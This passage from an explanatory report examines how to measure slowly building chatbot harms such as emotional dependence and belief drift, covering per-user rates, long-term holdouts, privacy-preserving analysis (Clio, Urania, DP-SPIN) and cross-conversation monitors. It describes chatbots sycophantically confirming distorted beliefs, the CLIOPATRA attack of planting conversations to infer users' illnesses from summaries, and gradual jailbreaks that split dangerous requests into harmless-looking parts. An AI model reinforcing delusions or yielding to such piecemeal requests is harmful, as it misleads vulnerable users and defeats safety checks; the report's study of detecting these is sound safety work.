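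The cause is still unknown. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise continued for months, so the researchers doubt that the release alone explains it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to leave feedback. For example, as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, fewer people may have complained about simple mistakes, which would make emotional conversations a larger share of the feedback.

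### What separate conversations leave out

Sharma and colleagues studied single transcripts and list as a limitation that privacy restrictions kept them from linking conversations by the same person. Some of their ratings depend on whether a user does something "regularly", which in practice can only mean several times within one conversation.

The study therefore can't measure how emotional dependence develops. If a user says they can't get through the day without Claude, the classifier can detect it, but the transcript may not show when this began or whether it is getting worse. The classifier will also miss people who never say so. If someone asks Claude about every small decision and opens a new conversation each time, the classifier might rate every conversation "none".

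Belief drift is just as hard to track. When reality distortion occurred, it usually escalated during the conversation, with the user building on each confirmation. This is useful evidence of how a single session can go wrong, but the study couldn't measure whether the user still held the belief the next day. A slow drift might appear only as a series of unrelated conversations, each rated "mild".

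### A rate per conversation is not a rate per user

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, who have 10,000 conversations in a month, and 100 of these conversations show signs of dependence. The rate per conversation is 1%. If 100 people had one such conversation each, the rate per user is 10%. If one person had all 100, the rate per user is 0.1%, and that person probably needs help.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. They multiply a rate per conversation by the number of conversations, and how many people would be involved can't be determined from their data.

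OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The share of users is five times the share of messages because the users who show these signs write mostly about other things. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

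A weekly rate per user doesn't show how long the signs last. If the same people show signs every week, 0.15% of users are affected over the whole year, which would suggest lasting dependence in a small group. If each week's cases were an independent random draw from the same users, about 7.5% of them would show signs at least once, which would suggest many people having a bad week. The published figure is the same in both cases, but OpenAI could tell them apart by linking users across weeks.

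Counting users also adds a source of error, because people with more conversations have more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. A user with three conversations a week has a 0.3% chance of at least one false flag, while a user with 50 has a 4.9% chance. Heavy users would look 16 times as likely to have a problem even if none of them did. OpenAI's earlier study largely avoided this by calculating the share of each user's conversations that triggered a classifier, instead of checking whether any conversation did.

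### How a steady total can hide a rise

A rate per user can also mislead when the mix of users changes. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and 5% of them show signs of dependence. Six months later, 8% of those users do, but 2,000 more people have joined, and only 3.5% of them show signs. The overall rate is still 5%, even though dependence has risen among the original users.

| | Users | Share with signs | Number with signs |
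|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Original users, six months later | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Newcomers | 2,000 | 3.5% | 70 |
| Everyone, six months later | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |

The total is 5% both times, so a company watching only that figure would miss the 60% rise in the number of original users with signs. Tracking people who started in the same period as a group reveals the rise. It also allows a fairer comparison between groups, at the same stage after joining. If the original users were also at 3.5% soon after they joined, the newcomers' rate may later rise as well.

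Data from a whole service can also overstate how much individual users change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Across the service, users' sentences became longer and their tasks more complex, which could suggest that people were learning to use the chatbot better. But when the researchers followed about 12,000 individuals, they found much smaller changes, with sentences growing by only 6% to 10%. Most of the overall trend came from new users who already behaved differently when they joined. The number of messages per conversation rose across the service but fell among moderately active users.

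The Copilot study is good evidence that trends in totals do not reliably show how individuals change. It is weaker evidence that chatbot users stay the same in ways relevant to gradual harm, because it did not measure attachment or beliefs and mostly reported averages.

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with WildChat, the public dataset used in several of the tests described earlier. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and many of its later conversations were automated requests that followed a template. WildChat also identifies users only by internet address, which can change or be shared, so it is a poor substitute for a company's own records of which users returned.

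### Users who leave, and measurements that change

Following users who joined in the same period works only while they keep using the service. Of the 1,000 original users in the earlier example, 80 now show signs of dependence. If 40 of them quit in distress and 160 users without signs also leave, 40 of the remaining 800 show signs, and the rate falls from 8% back to 5%. Departures can also raise the rate when no individual user has changed. If the original 50 people with signs all stay while 375 others lose interest and leave, the rate among the remaining users rises from 5% to 8%.

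Enough users leave that analyses of usage data should account for them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A company's logs can show that such people left, but not whether they left because they were better, worse or bored. The company would have to survey them to find out. It should also report how many people left alongside any rate it gives for those who stayed. OpenAI's rule of including only people with at least 14 days of use could have excluded some who stopped early because of a bad experience.

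An update to the chatbot can also change the rate suddenly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. A classifier that reads the chatbot's replies would show a large improvement, but users who were already dependent could remain so. With a classifier that reads users' messages, the problem is that people may confide less in a chatbot that has become more reserved. Comparing groups of users who joined at different times helps a little, because an update affects every group in the same calendar week, whereas an effect of long use should appear at about the same time after joining.

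Changes to the classifier can be just as misleading. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of attachment and the classifier finds all of them, but also wrongly flags 0.05% of users. The company reports 0.15%. If a new version wrongly flags 0.10%, the reported rate rises by a third, to 0.20%, even though no one's behavior has changed. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones for this kind of reason. The company could measure the difference by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations, if it still has some of the older ones.

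### Withholding a feature for months

A company can avoid most of these problems with a long-term holdout, an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of users does not get a feature that everyone else gets. For example, a company about to let its chatbot remember past conversations could withhold that feature from a random group for six months. It would compare the two groups' usage and survey answers after one, three and six months, counting everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who had stopped using the chatbot.

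Newcomers would not distort the comparison, because both groups would contain only people assigned at the start. Other updates and new classifiers would affect both groups at the same time. If the gap between the groups widened from one survey to the next, that would suggest the harm was building up. As a further check, the company could give a third group the feature halfway through and, on the final date, compare people with six months, three months and no months of exposure.

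The large number of users would be a great advantage. Suppose the feature raised the share of users with signs of dependence from 0.15% to 0.18%. At the same 80% power as the loneliness trials, detecting this increase would take about 287,000 people in each group. No university could recruit that many, but the two groups together would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Other online services already run experiments this long, but rarely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, but at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or longer. The experts agreed that long tests rarely reverse the result of short ones. In 200 Netflix experiments, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched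 the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The exceptions are more relevant to chatbots. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Sycophancy may have a similar effect if people enjoy it at first and tire of it later. However, these experiments measured activity. Greater use of a chatbot after two years could mean that it is helpful or that people can't stop, so a company would also have to ask users how they are doing.

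A long holdout also needs a clear purpose. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies often leave such tests running and eventually end them without learning anything. It recommends them mainly when there is a strong reason to expect people's response to a feature to change over time. Cumulative harm is one such reason.

No chatbot provider appears to have published a long-term holdout that measured emotional dependence or belief drift. The closest published test by a provider may be in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors at Microsoft. In this six-month trial, a random half of 7,137 office workers got an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. The trial is evidence that such a comparison can run for half a year, but it was designed to measure how people worked.

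Outside researchers have measured more relevant outcomes, but over a much shorter time. In the trial where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. The change in loneliness did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day. This could mean that the effects of AI use build up over years, but people chose when to join, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

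The same trial also shows why usage data are useful. Two weeks after it ended, people who had taken the long break reported using AI considerably less than the comparison group. But records from the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference in the number of messages or time spent. Both results could be right, because the records covered fewer people and only one chatbot. Still, a survey alone would have made a lasting change seem more certain than the evidence supports.

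For a company, getting consent is harder than getting a large enough sample. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* argues that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. Those who agree may differ from other users, but randomizing among them would still give a fair comparison. Some people in the holdout group would probably get the missing feature from another chatbot, which would make its effect look smaller. Withholding the feature from that group starting at launch would at least avoid the distress of taking it away later.

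## Studying usage data without exposing users

A company that wants to know whether a user is changing has to link that user's conversations, and linked conversations are easier to trace to a person. Suppose a user of a service with 10 million users mentions their town in one conversation, their job in another and an illness in a third. If one user in 1,000 lives in the town, 10,000 users match. If one in 500 of those has the job, about 20 match. If one in 100 of those has the illness, the person who wrote the messages is probably the only match.

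Several months of a user's conversations contain many facts that could identify that person, often next to very private things they have written. Companies have mostly avoided this problem by analyzing each conversation separately and publishing only results about large groups.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

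1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the conversations whose lists are similar.
3. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger language model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
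5. A language model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio counts a detail as private if it could identify one person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. When the researchers checked a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category, and 84% of a second set about disturbing or forbidden subjects. Analyzing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

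These figures are good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but emotional dependence is harder to detect. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behavior, so the accuracy figures are not evidence for such results.

Clio also treats each conversation separately, as the disempowerment study did. If a user returns forty times with the same worry, Clio will either discard those conversations along with their cluster or include them as forty unconnected entries in a large one. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, however serious, because it only identifies patterns that many conversations share.

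### Several layers can still leak

Clio's privacy protection depends on language models following instructions to leave out private details. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single step is perfect, so they use several, each meant to catch what the others miss. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy because one is hard to prove for free text written by a model.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) reported that an attacker could defeat several of these layers at once. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, adds conversations to the data that Clio will analyze, and reads the published summaries. The researchers tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They added artificial medical conversations to real ones from WildChat and tried to learn the illness in each artificial one.

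When Claude models ran the copy, an attacker who knew the person's age, sex and one symptom could use the summaries to identify the illness in 39% of cases. A language model guessing from the same facts without the summaries was right in 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only after finding a matching summary, answered in 17% of cases and was right every time.

The risk was lower in larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack extracted the illness from 26% of the target conversations in a dataset of 1,000, but from 2% in a dataset of 100,000. A typical user in a large study would probably be safe from this attack, but a few users would be exposed and have no way of knowing it. These tests left out Clio's final automated check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable.

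Before publishing clusters from three outside research projects in August 2026, Anthropic tested its protections by giving privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. The specialists could not identify anyone. Anthropic considers attacks using planted conversations impractical, because an attacker would have to guess when a study was sampling, and the planted conversations would then have to be randomly selected and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that someone close to an outside study could know its design, and that malicious users already send chatbots huge numbers of messages.

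The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published clusters will struggle to identify anyone, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who can also influence the data. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how hard such an attack would be in practice.

Anthropic argues that combining several studies would not help an attacker much, because each study uses its own random sample and time period. Research on cumulative harm that followed the same users for months would remove that protection. Anthropic says it would revisit its judgment if it ever supported longitudinal research.

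### A guarantee for one conversation

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record or person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

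The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it can be zero.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain conversation is in the data. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no published result can raise that estimate above 52.5%. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73%, and with an ε of 5 it is 99.3%, which gives almost no protection. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker wrote all the other conversations.

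Procedures meet this definition by adding random noise. If one record can change a count by at most 1, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, built Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with such a guarantee. Urania also summarizes conversations and converts them into lists of numbers, but the later steps are different:

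1. A clustering algorithm with built-in noise chooses the centers of the clusters, so that no single conversation has much influence on them.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, using a list prepared in advance. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords.
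4. A language model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The final model has no access to the conversations, so it has nothing to leak except the keywords. A conversation written to trick the earlier model could still add only five keywords to the counts. The total budget is the sum of the budgets for the three noisy steps:

ε = ε(clusters) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

The guarantee also requires the keyword list to come from public data or another differentially private procedure. It covers only what Urania publishes, and programs inside the company still process the original conversations.

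Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. Their published statistics together used a privacy budget (ε) of at most 0.04, with δ equal to zero. This protects a single conversation very strongly. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular conversation was in the data could raise that estimate to only 51% after seeing the statistics.

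### Heavy users get weaker protection

Removing one conversation from the data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Each further removal can change it by at most the same factor again, so removing all k of a user's conversations can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). A guarantee of ε for one conversation therefore weakens to kε for a user with k of them.

The table applies this to a budget of 0.04 per conversation. The last column shows how far the published results could raise someone's estimate of the probability that a user's conversations are in the data, starting from 50%.

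| Conversations by one user | Budget for the user | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |
| 250 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and the actual leak may be far smaller. Few people hold 100 conversations about images in three months, the period Tucker-Ray and colleagues studied. But someone who opens a companion chatbot several times a day could reach 250 conversations in two or three months. The privacy guarantee is therefore weakest for the users most relevant to research on emotional dependence.

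When a company promises every user a privacy budget of 1, it is usually better to limit how much any one user can contribute than to add more noise. If some users had 1,000 conversations, each conversation could have a budget of only 0.001, which would require 1,000 times as much noise as if every user had one conversation.

Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, takes this approach with a system called DP-SPIN, published in September 2026. It starts with a fixed list of themes, drawn from public or separate data. A program divides each record, such as a review or a conversation, among a few themes, with a total weight of at most 1. DP-SPIN then adds up each user's weights and scales them down if their total is above a limit B:

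contribution = U · B / max(B, |U|)

The system caps how much each user can contribute across all themes. Suppose the cap is 1 and a user has 40 conversations, 30 about loneliness and 10 about work. The system scales these counts down to 0.75 for loneliness and 0.25 for work, so removing all 40 conversations changes the theme totals by no more than 1 combined. It then adds up all users' contributions, adds noise in proportion to the cap, and publishes the themes with the largest totals.

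Razeghi tested this protection for whole users on Amazon and Yelp reviews, with B set to 1. At every privacy budget tested, the two versions that added noise to every theme published ten themes with nearly all the weight of the true top ten. A version that used part of its budget to choose the themes did worse when the budget was small.

This is encouraging, but chat logs would be a harder test. Many of the Amazon reviewers had written only one review, so the limit did not affect them, whereas it would remove most of a heavy chatbot user's weight. Razeghi also compared the published themes with totals calculated after the limit was applied, so the accuracy figures do not reflect what the limit removed.

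For cumulative harm, that loss could be serious. Suppose a user goes from 10 conversations a month to 100, and half are about loneliness in both months. With B at 1, the user adds 0.5 to the loneliness total each month, so the total doesn't reflect the tenfold increase. Detecting growing use would require a different measure, such as whether each user's number of conversations had risen.

### What the noise costs

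Suppose a service gives every user a weekly risk score based on all their conversations, and for 12 weeks it publishes the number of users whose score rose that week. Each user has a total privacy budget of ε = 1 and can change each weekly count by at most 1.

Splitting the budget equally leaves 1/12 for each count. The Laplace noise then has a scale of 12 and a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 users, regardless of how many users there are. The table shows the effect of this noise if scores rise for 1% of users.

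| Users in the group | Users whose score rose | Noise as a share of the group | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.017% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.17% | 17% |
| 200 | 2 | 8.5% | 850% |

The noise is negligible for 100,000 users, but for 200 users, such as the teenagers in a small pilot, it is over eight times the count, and the published number would be useless.

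Rare harms cause the same problem even in large groups. In the earlier example of a long-term holdout, the share of users showing signs of dependence rose from 0.15% to 0.18%. Among 100,000 users, that is a rise from 150 people to 180. The noise in the difference between two weekly counts is about 24, so a rise of 30 would be hard to tell from chance. Among a million users, the rise would be 300 and the noise would still be about 24.

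Privacy protections therefore make rare harms and small groups the hardest to study. Clio's minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect without using a formula. After the audit, Anthropic said it would raise these minimums substantially, which would protect users better but hide more small clusters.

Publishing weekly counts for a year on the same total budget would also raise the noise in each count from 17 to about 74. If the service accepts a small δ, it can use Gaussian noise, which grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of weeks. The service could also start a new budget every quarter, but then the budgets for a user who stayed all year would add up to 4.

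It is often better to publish less. The service could follow each user internally for 12 weeks, then publish only the number of users whose scores rose over the whole period. The noise added to that count would have a standard deviation of only 1.4. Differential privacy allows a company to link a user's conversations, and here linking them gives a more useful result than 12 separate counts. But users would have to trust the company with the linked records, and nobody outside the company could see when the scores began to rise.

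### Clusters that change between runs

Even without noise, clusters are a poor way to measure change over time. Suppose Clio finds a cluster of 3,000 conversations in May in which people seek comfort late at night. In June there are 3,300, but Clio divides them into 1,700 about insomnia and 1,600 about loneliness. Someone comparing the two reports might think the original problem had halved or gone away, when it had grown by 10%.

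Anthropic notes that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so the clusters can change even if usage hasn't. It also warns that cluster titles tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Claude may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", for example, and a title often fits the most worrying conversations in a cluster better than the typical ones. Anthropic strongly recommends against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Razeghi makes a similar point about Urania, whose clusters also depend on the data in each run.

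Fixed categories avoid this problem. A company can ask the same question, with the same permitted answers, about every month's conversations, as long as it uses the same model to answer each time. However, the categories cover only harms that someone thought of in advance, so it makes sense to use clusters to discover an unexpected pattern and then write a fixed question to measure it.

Writing a good question is difficult when nobody can check the answers against the conversations. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic (2026) let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each study about 250,000 conversations, but showed them only categories and percentages. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the transcripts, but WildChat users have more casual and creative conversations than Claude users. Some questions that worked well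 on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording was at fault.

A question about dependence could easily skew the results. If Claude has to say what the user relies on it for, with no option to answer "nothing", it will report some form of reliance in every conversation.

### Why group results can't help one person

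A group result that protects privacy hardly changes when one person is removed from the data, so it can't be used to find the person who needs help. Differential privacy sets an exact limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Suppose a program uses only the published results, with ε = 1 for each user and δ = 0, to decide whether to send Maria a message offering support. If it would send the message 1% of the time without Maria's conversations in the data, it would send it at most 2.7% of the time with them, even if she has written about suicide every day for a month.

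Anthropic says the research version of Clio never analyzes a specific individual's behavior. But according to Tamkin and colleagues, the company turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check for safety investigations, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. In one such investigation, Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the conversations were evidence of coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

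Finding a user whose condition is slowly getting worse would require a similar exception to link conversations by person instead of by topic. The account would have to retain some record of that person, such as a running summary or a series of scores.

### Asking users to donate their data

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by asking people to share their conversations. They can then read a user's sessions in order, check a classifier's mistakes, and ask the user how life was going at the time. Much of the evidence on individual trajectories already comes from donated conversations, including the logs of the 19 users with delusions and the companion transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed.

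Donors can also agree to let researchers study their chats in more detail than would be acceptable without consent. This is most valuable for small groups, where noise would otherwise hide the result. However, a donor's consent does not cover other people mentioned in the transcripts, such as a partner whose drinking the donor describes, so researchers still need to restrict access and remove names.

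The main scientific weakness of data donation is that donors choose themselves. Suppose 2% of a service's users are getting worse. If half of the other users agree to donate but only a quarter of those getting worse do, about 1% of donors will be people who are getting worse. The bias could also run the other way, if people who feel harmed are especially keen to tell someone.

Donations are also too few to catch rare harms by chance. In the trial where people gave up AI assistants, 326 participants shared their ChatGPT records. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, a group of 326 would include about 0.5 such users on average.

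Asking for consent before anything goes wrong would reduce some of these problems. Anthropic's terms for its interview studies are a step in this direction. The terms allow Anthropic to analyze a participant's answers across studies to see how their views change, and to combine those answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. This data is still much less than a full record of the participant's conversations.

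A fuller study could invite a random sample of new users to share their conversations for a year and answer a short survey every month. Researchers would have a baseline from before heavy use began and would know how many people refused. They could also ask everyone invited, including those who refused to share conversations, to answer the first survey, which would show whether lonelier people were less willing to share them.

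## Monitors that follow one user across conversations

Donated conversations can show how harm develops, but they don't help a user who is getting worse now. To help that person, a company needs a monitor that follows them across conversations. The monitor's record of the user can be text, such as a note about something the user said, or a number that rises and falls.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

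OpenAI introduced a text version for ChatGPT in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. For example, a user might write about wanting to hurt a former colleague, then open a new conversation a few days later and ask how to find someone's home address. The second request looks ordinary unless ChatGPT has a note about the first conversation.

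A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI says they are not general personalization or long-term memory. When a summary is relevant, ChatGPT may refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation or suggest a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

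OpenAI keeps the summaries for a "limited time" but doesn't specify how long. It may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. If the summaries also lasted 30 days, they would cover at most five of the ten weekly mentions of depressive thoughts at any one time in the example from Mitchell and colleagues.

OpenAI tested the system on artificial conversations designed to be difficult. When the warning signs were in separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, related training improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

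These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the absolute rates. A 52% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%, which would leave very different numbers of failures. Before the change, the model must have given the intended response in at most 66% of the harm-to-others cases, since a 52% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. The tests are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where such cases are rare and less carefully constructed. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for the missing rates.

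In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small inaccuracy, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth gets the lowest possible score. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, so the system does not seem to make ChatGPT noticeably worse for most people.

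The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence or belief drift. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. Adding dependence to the list of topics would not be enough, because a model can write down an event such as a threat or a mention of suicide, but dependence may grow without any such event.

### A running risk score

A monitor can also keep a number. Statisticians have long used a rule called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect small but lasting changes, for instance in the output of a factory. After each conversation, the monitor updates the user's running score S:

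S = max(0, previous S + new score − allowance)

The new score is a classifier's rating of the latest conversation. The allowance is the amount of risk the monitor treats as normal. Conversations that score above the allowance increase S, and those that score below it decrease S, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

The table applies this rule to three users, with an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 10. The first two are from the earlier example, where one user's weekly score rose from 1 to 10 and the other's fell from 10 to 1. The third user scores 6 every week.

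| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, rising user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| S, falling user | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| S, steady user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The rule is useful for the steady user. A classifier with a threshold of 7 would flag none of this user's conversations, but the running score reaches 10 in week 10. The rule is less useful for the rising user, whom the classifier would flag in week 7 and the running score only in week 9. The running score is also slow to reflect recovery. By week 8 the falling user's conversations score only 3, but S is still 12.

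A sensible monitor would also keep an ordinary classifier for obvious danger, so that it can flag someone who writes about a plan to die tonight even if there are no earlier conversations to draw on.

### Setting the allowance, and counting time

If the allowance is too low, ordinary conversations push S up and almost everyone eventually triggers an alarm. If it is too high, S stays near zero even for people who are getting worse. Suppose conversation scores average 0 for unaffected users and 0.3 for affected users, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the scores are independent and the threshold is 10, a standard approximation gives the following averages.

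| Allowance | Conversations before an alarm, affected user | Conversations before an alarm, unaffected user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37 | 190 |
| 0.15 | 53 | 540 |
| 0.25 | 89 | 2,100 |

A larger allowance gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem.

These figures are measured in conversations, but harm develops over days and weeks. With an allowance of 0.15, an unaffected user who has ten conversations a day would trigger a false alarm about every 54 days, while one who has a single conversation a week would trigger one about every ten years. For an affected user who has one conversation a week, the alarm would take a year to go off. Heavy use alone therefore makes a person look riskier, as it does in weekly counts of flagged users.

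One way to account for time is to let S fade between conversations. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) recommend something similar for their detector, so that its score reflects recent exposure. They also warn that a short window can miss a subject that comes up at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

Fading can make slow harm much harder to detect. Suppose each mention of depressive thoughts adds 1 to S after the allowance, and S halves every week. Ten mentions in one day would bring S to about 10, but ten weekly mentions would never bring it above 2. The weekly pattern would score lower, although Mitchell and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous. With a half-life of ten weeks, the ten weekly mentions would bring S to about 7.5.

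Another solution is to average all of a user's conversations in a week before updating S. Ten mentions in one day then count as one bad week, while one mention a week for ten weeks counts as ten bad weeks. This also stops heavy users from accumulating risk faster because they talk more, but the monitor would then have to track the amount of use separately.

### How much can thirty conversations reveal?

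Combining conversations helps most when each one provides new information. Suppose, as before, that affected users' conversations score only 0.3 SD higher on average. If a monitor compares one conversation from an affected user with one from an unaffected user, the affected user's will score higher 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

Averaging n conversations reduces the random variation. If the scores of one user's conversations have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of that user's average is:

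spread = √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

The chance that the affected user has the higher average is then Φ(0.3 / (√2 × spread)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With 30 independent conversations, ρ is 0 and the spread is 0.18, so the monitor ranks the two users correctly 88% of the time.

Real conversations are unlikely to be independent, because some people always write gloomily. If the correlation between conversations is 0.2, the spread shrinks only to 0.48 and the monitor is right 67% of the time. Collecting more conversations can't raise that above 68%, because by the thirtieth, a new conversation mostly repeats information from the earlier ones.

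Even a monitor that ranks users well can produce mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are affected, and the company sets the threshold so that 1% of unaffected users trigger an alarm, which produces 999 false alarms. With 30 independent conversations per user, the monitor catches about 25 of the 100 affected users, so there are about 40 false alarms for every true one.

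| What the monitor compares | Affected user ranks higher | Affected users caught | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 58% | 2.1% | 470 |
| 30 independent conversations | 88% | 25% | 40 |
| 30 conversations with a correlation of 0.2 | 67% | 4.5% | 220 |
| The same 30, minus the user's average over 30 earlier ones | 82% | 15% | 66 |

The last row subtracts a personal baseline, which is each user's earlier average. This removes the correlation if it comes entirely from stable differences between people. It recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the company has to keep records for longer. A baseline would help less if the correlation came from something temporary, such as a bad month at work.

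Raising the threshold is a poor solution. If only 0.1% of unaffected users triggered an alarm, the monitor with independent conversations would still produce about 13 false alarms for every true one and would catch only 7% of affected users.

All these results depend on the assumed difference of 0.3 SD and the correlation of 0.2. A company could estimate both from its own records if it had independent evidence, such as surveys, of which users were getting worse. Without that evidence, it can't tell what fraction of its alarms are correct, though it can still measure how often they occur.

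### What tests of such monitors have covered

There is little published evidence on how well a monitor would work over weeks. Mishra and colleagues designed their detector to catch risk that builds up, but they tested it on single conversations. Their main test used 1,200 artificial conversations with eight user messages each. In half of them, the user tried to get forbidden help gradually, for example by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. The other half were harmless conversations on similar topics.

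The detector tracks how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and whether it is refusing less often. A simple weighted sum of these signals ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 60% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. A small neural network trained on the same kind of conversations ranked them correctly 99% of the time and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

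That advantage shrank when a language model reworded the conversations. The network's ranking accuracy fell to 83%, and it flagged 42.5% of the harmless conversations. A version that Mishra and colleagues had trained to rely less on the type of attack had 92% ranking accuracy and flagged 17.5% of the harmless conversations. They also tested their detectors on types of attack left out of training, and for two of the types the results were often worse than chance. The types did not include dependence or belief drift, so these results give no reason to expect the detector to recognize either.

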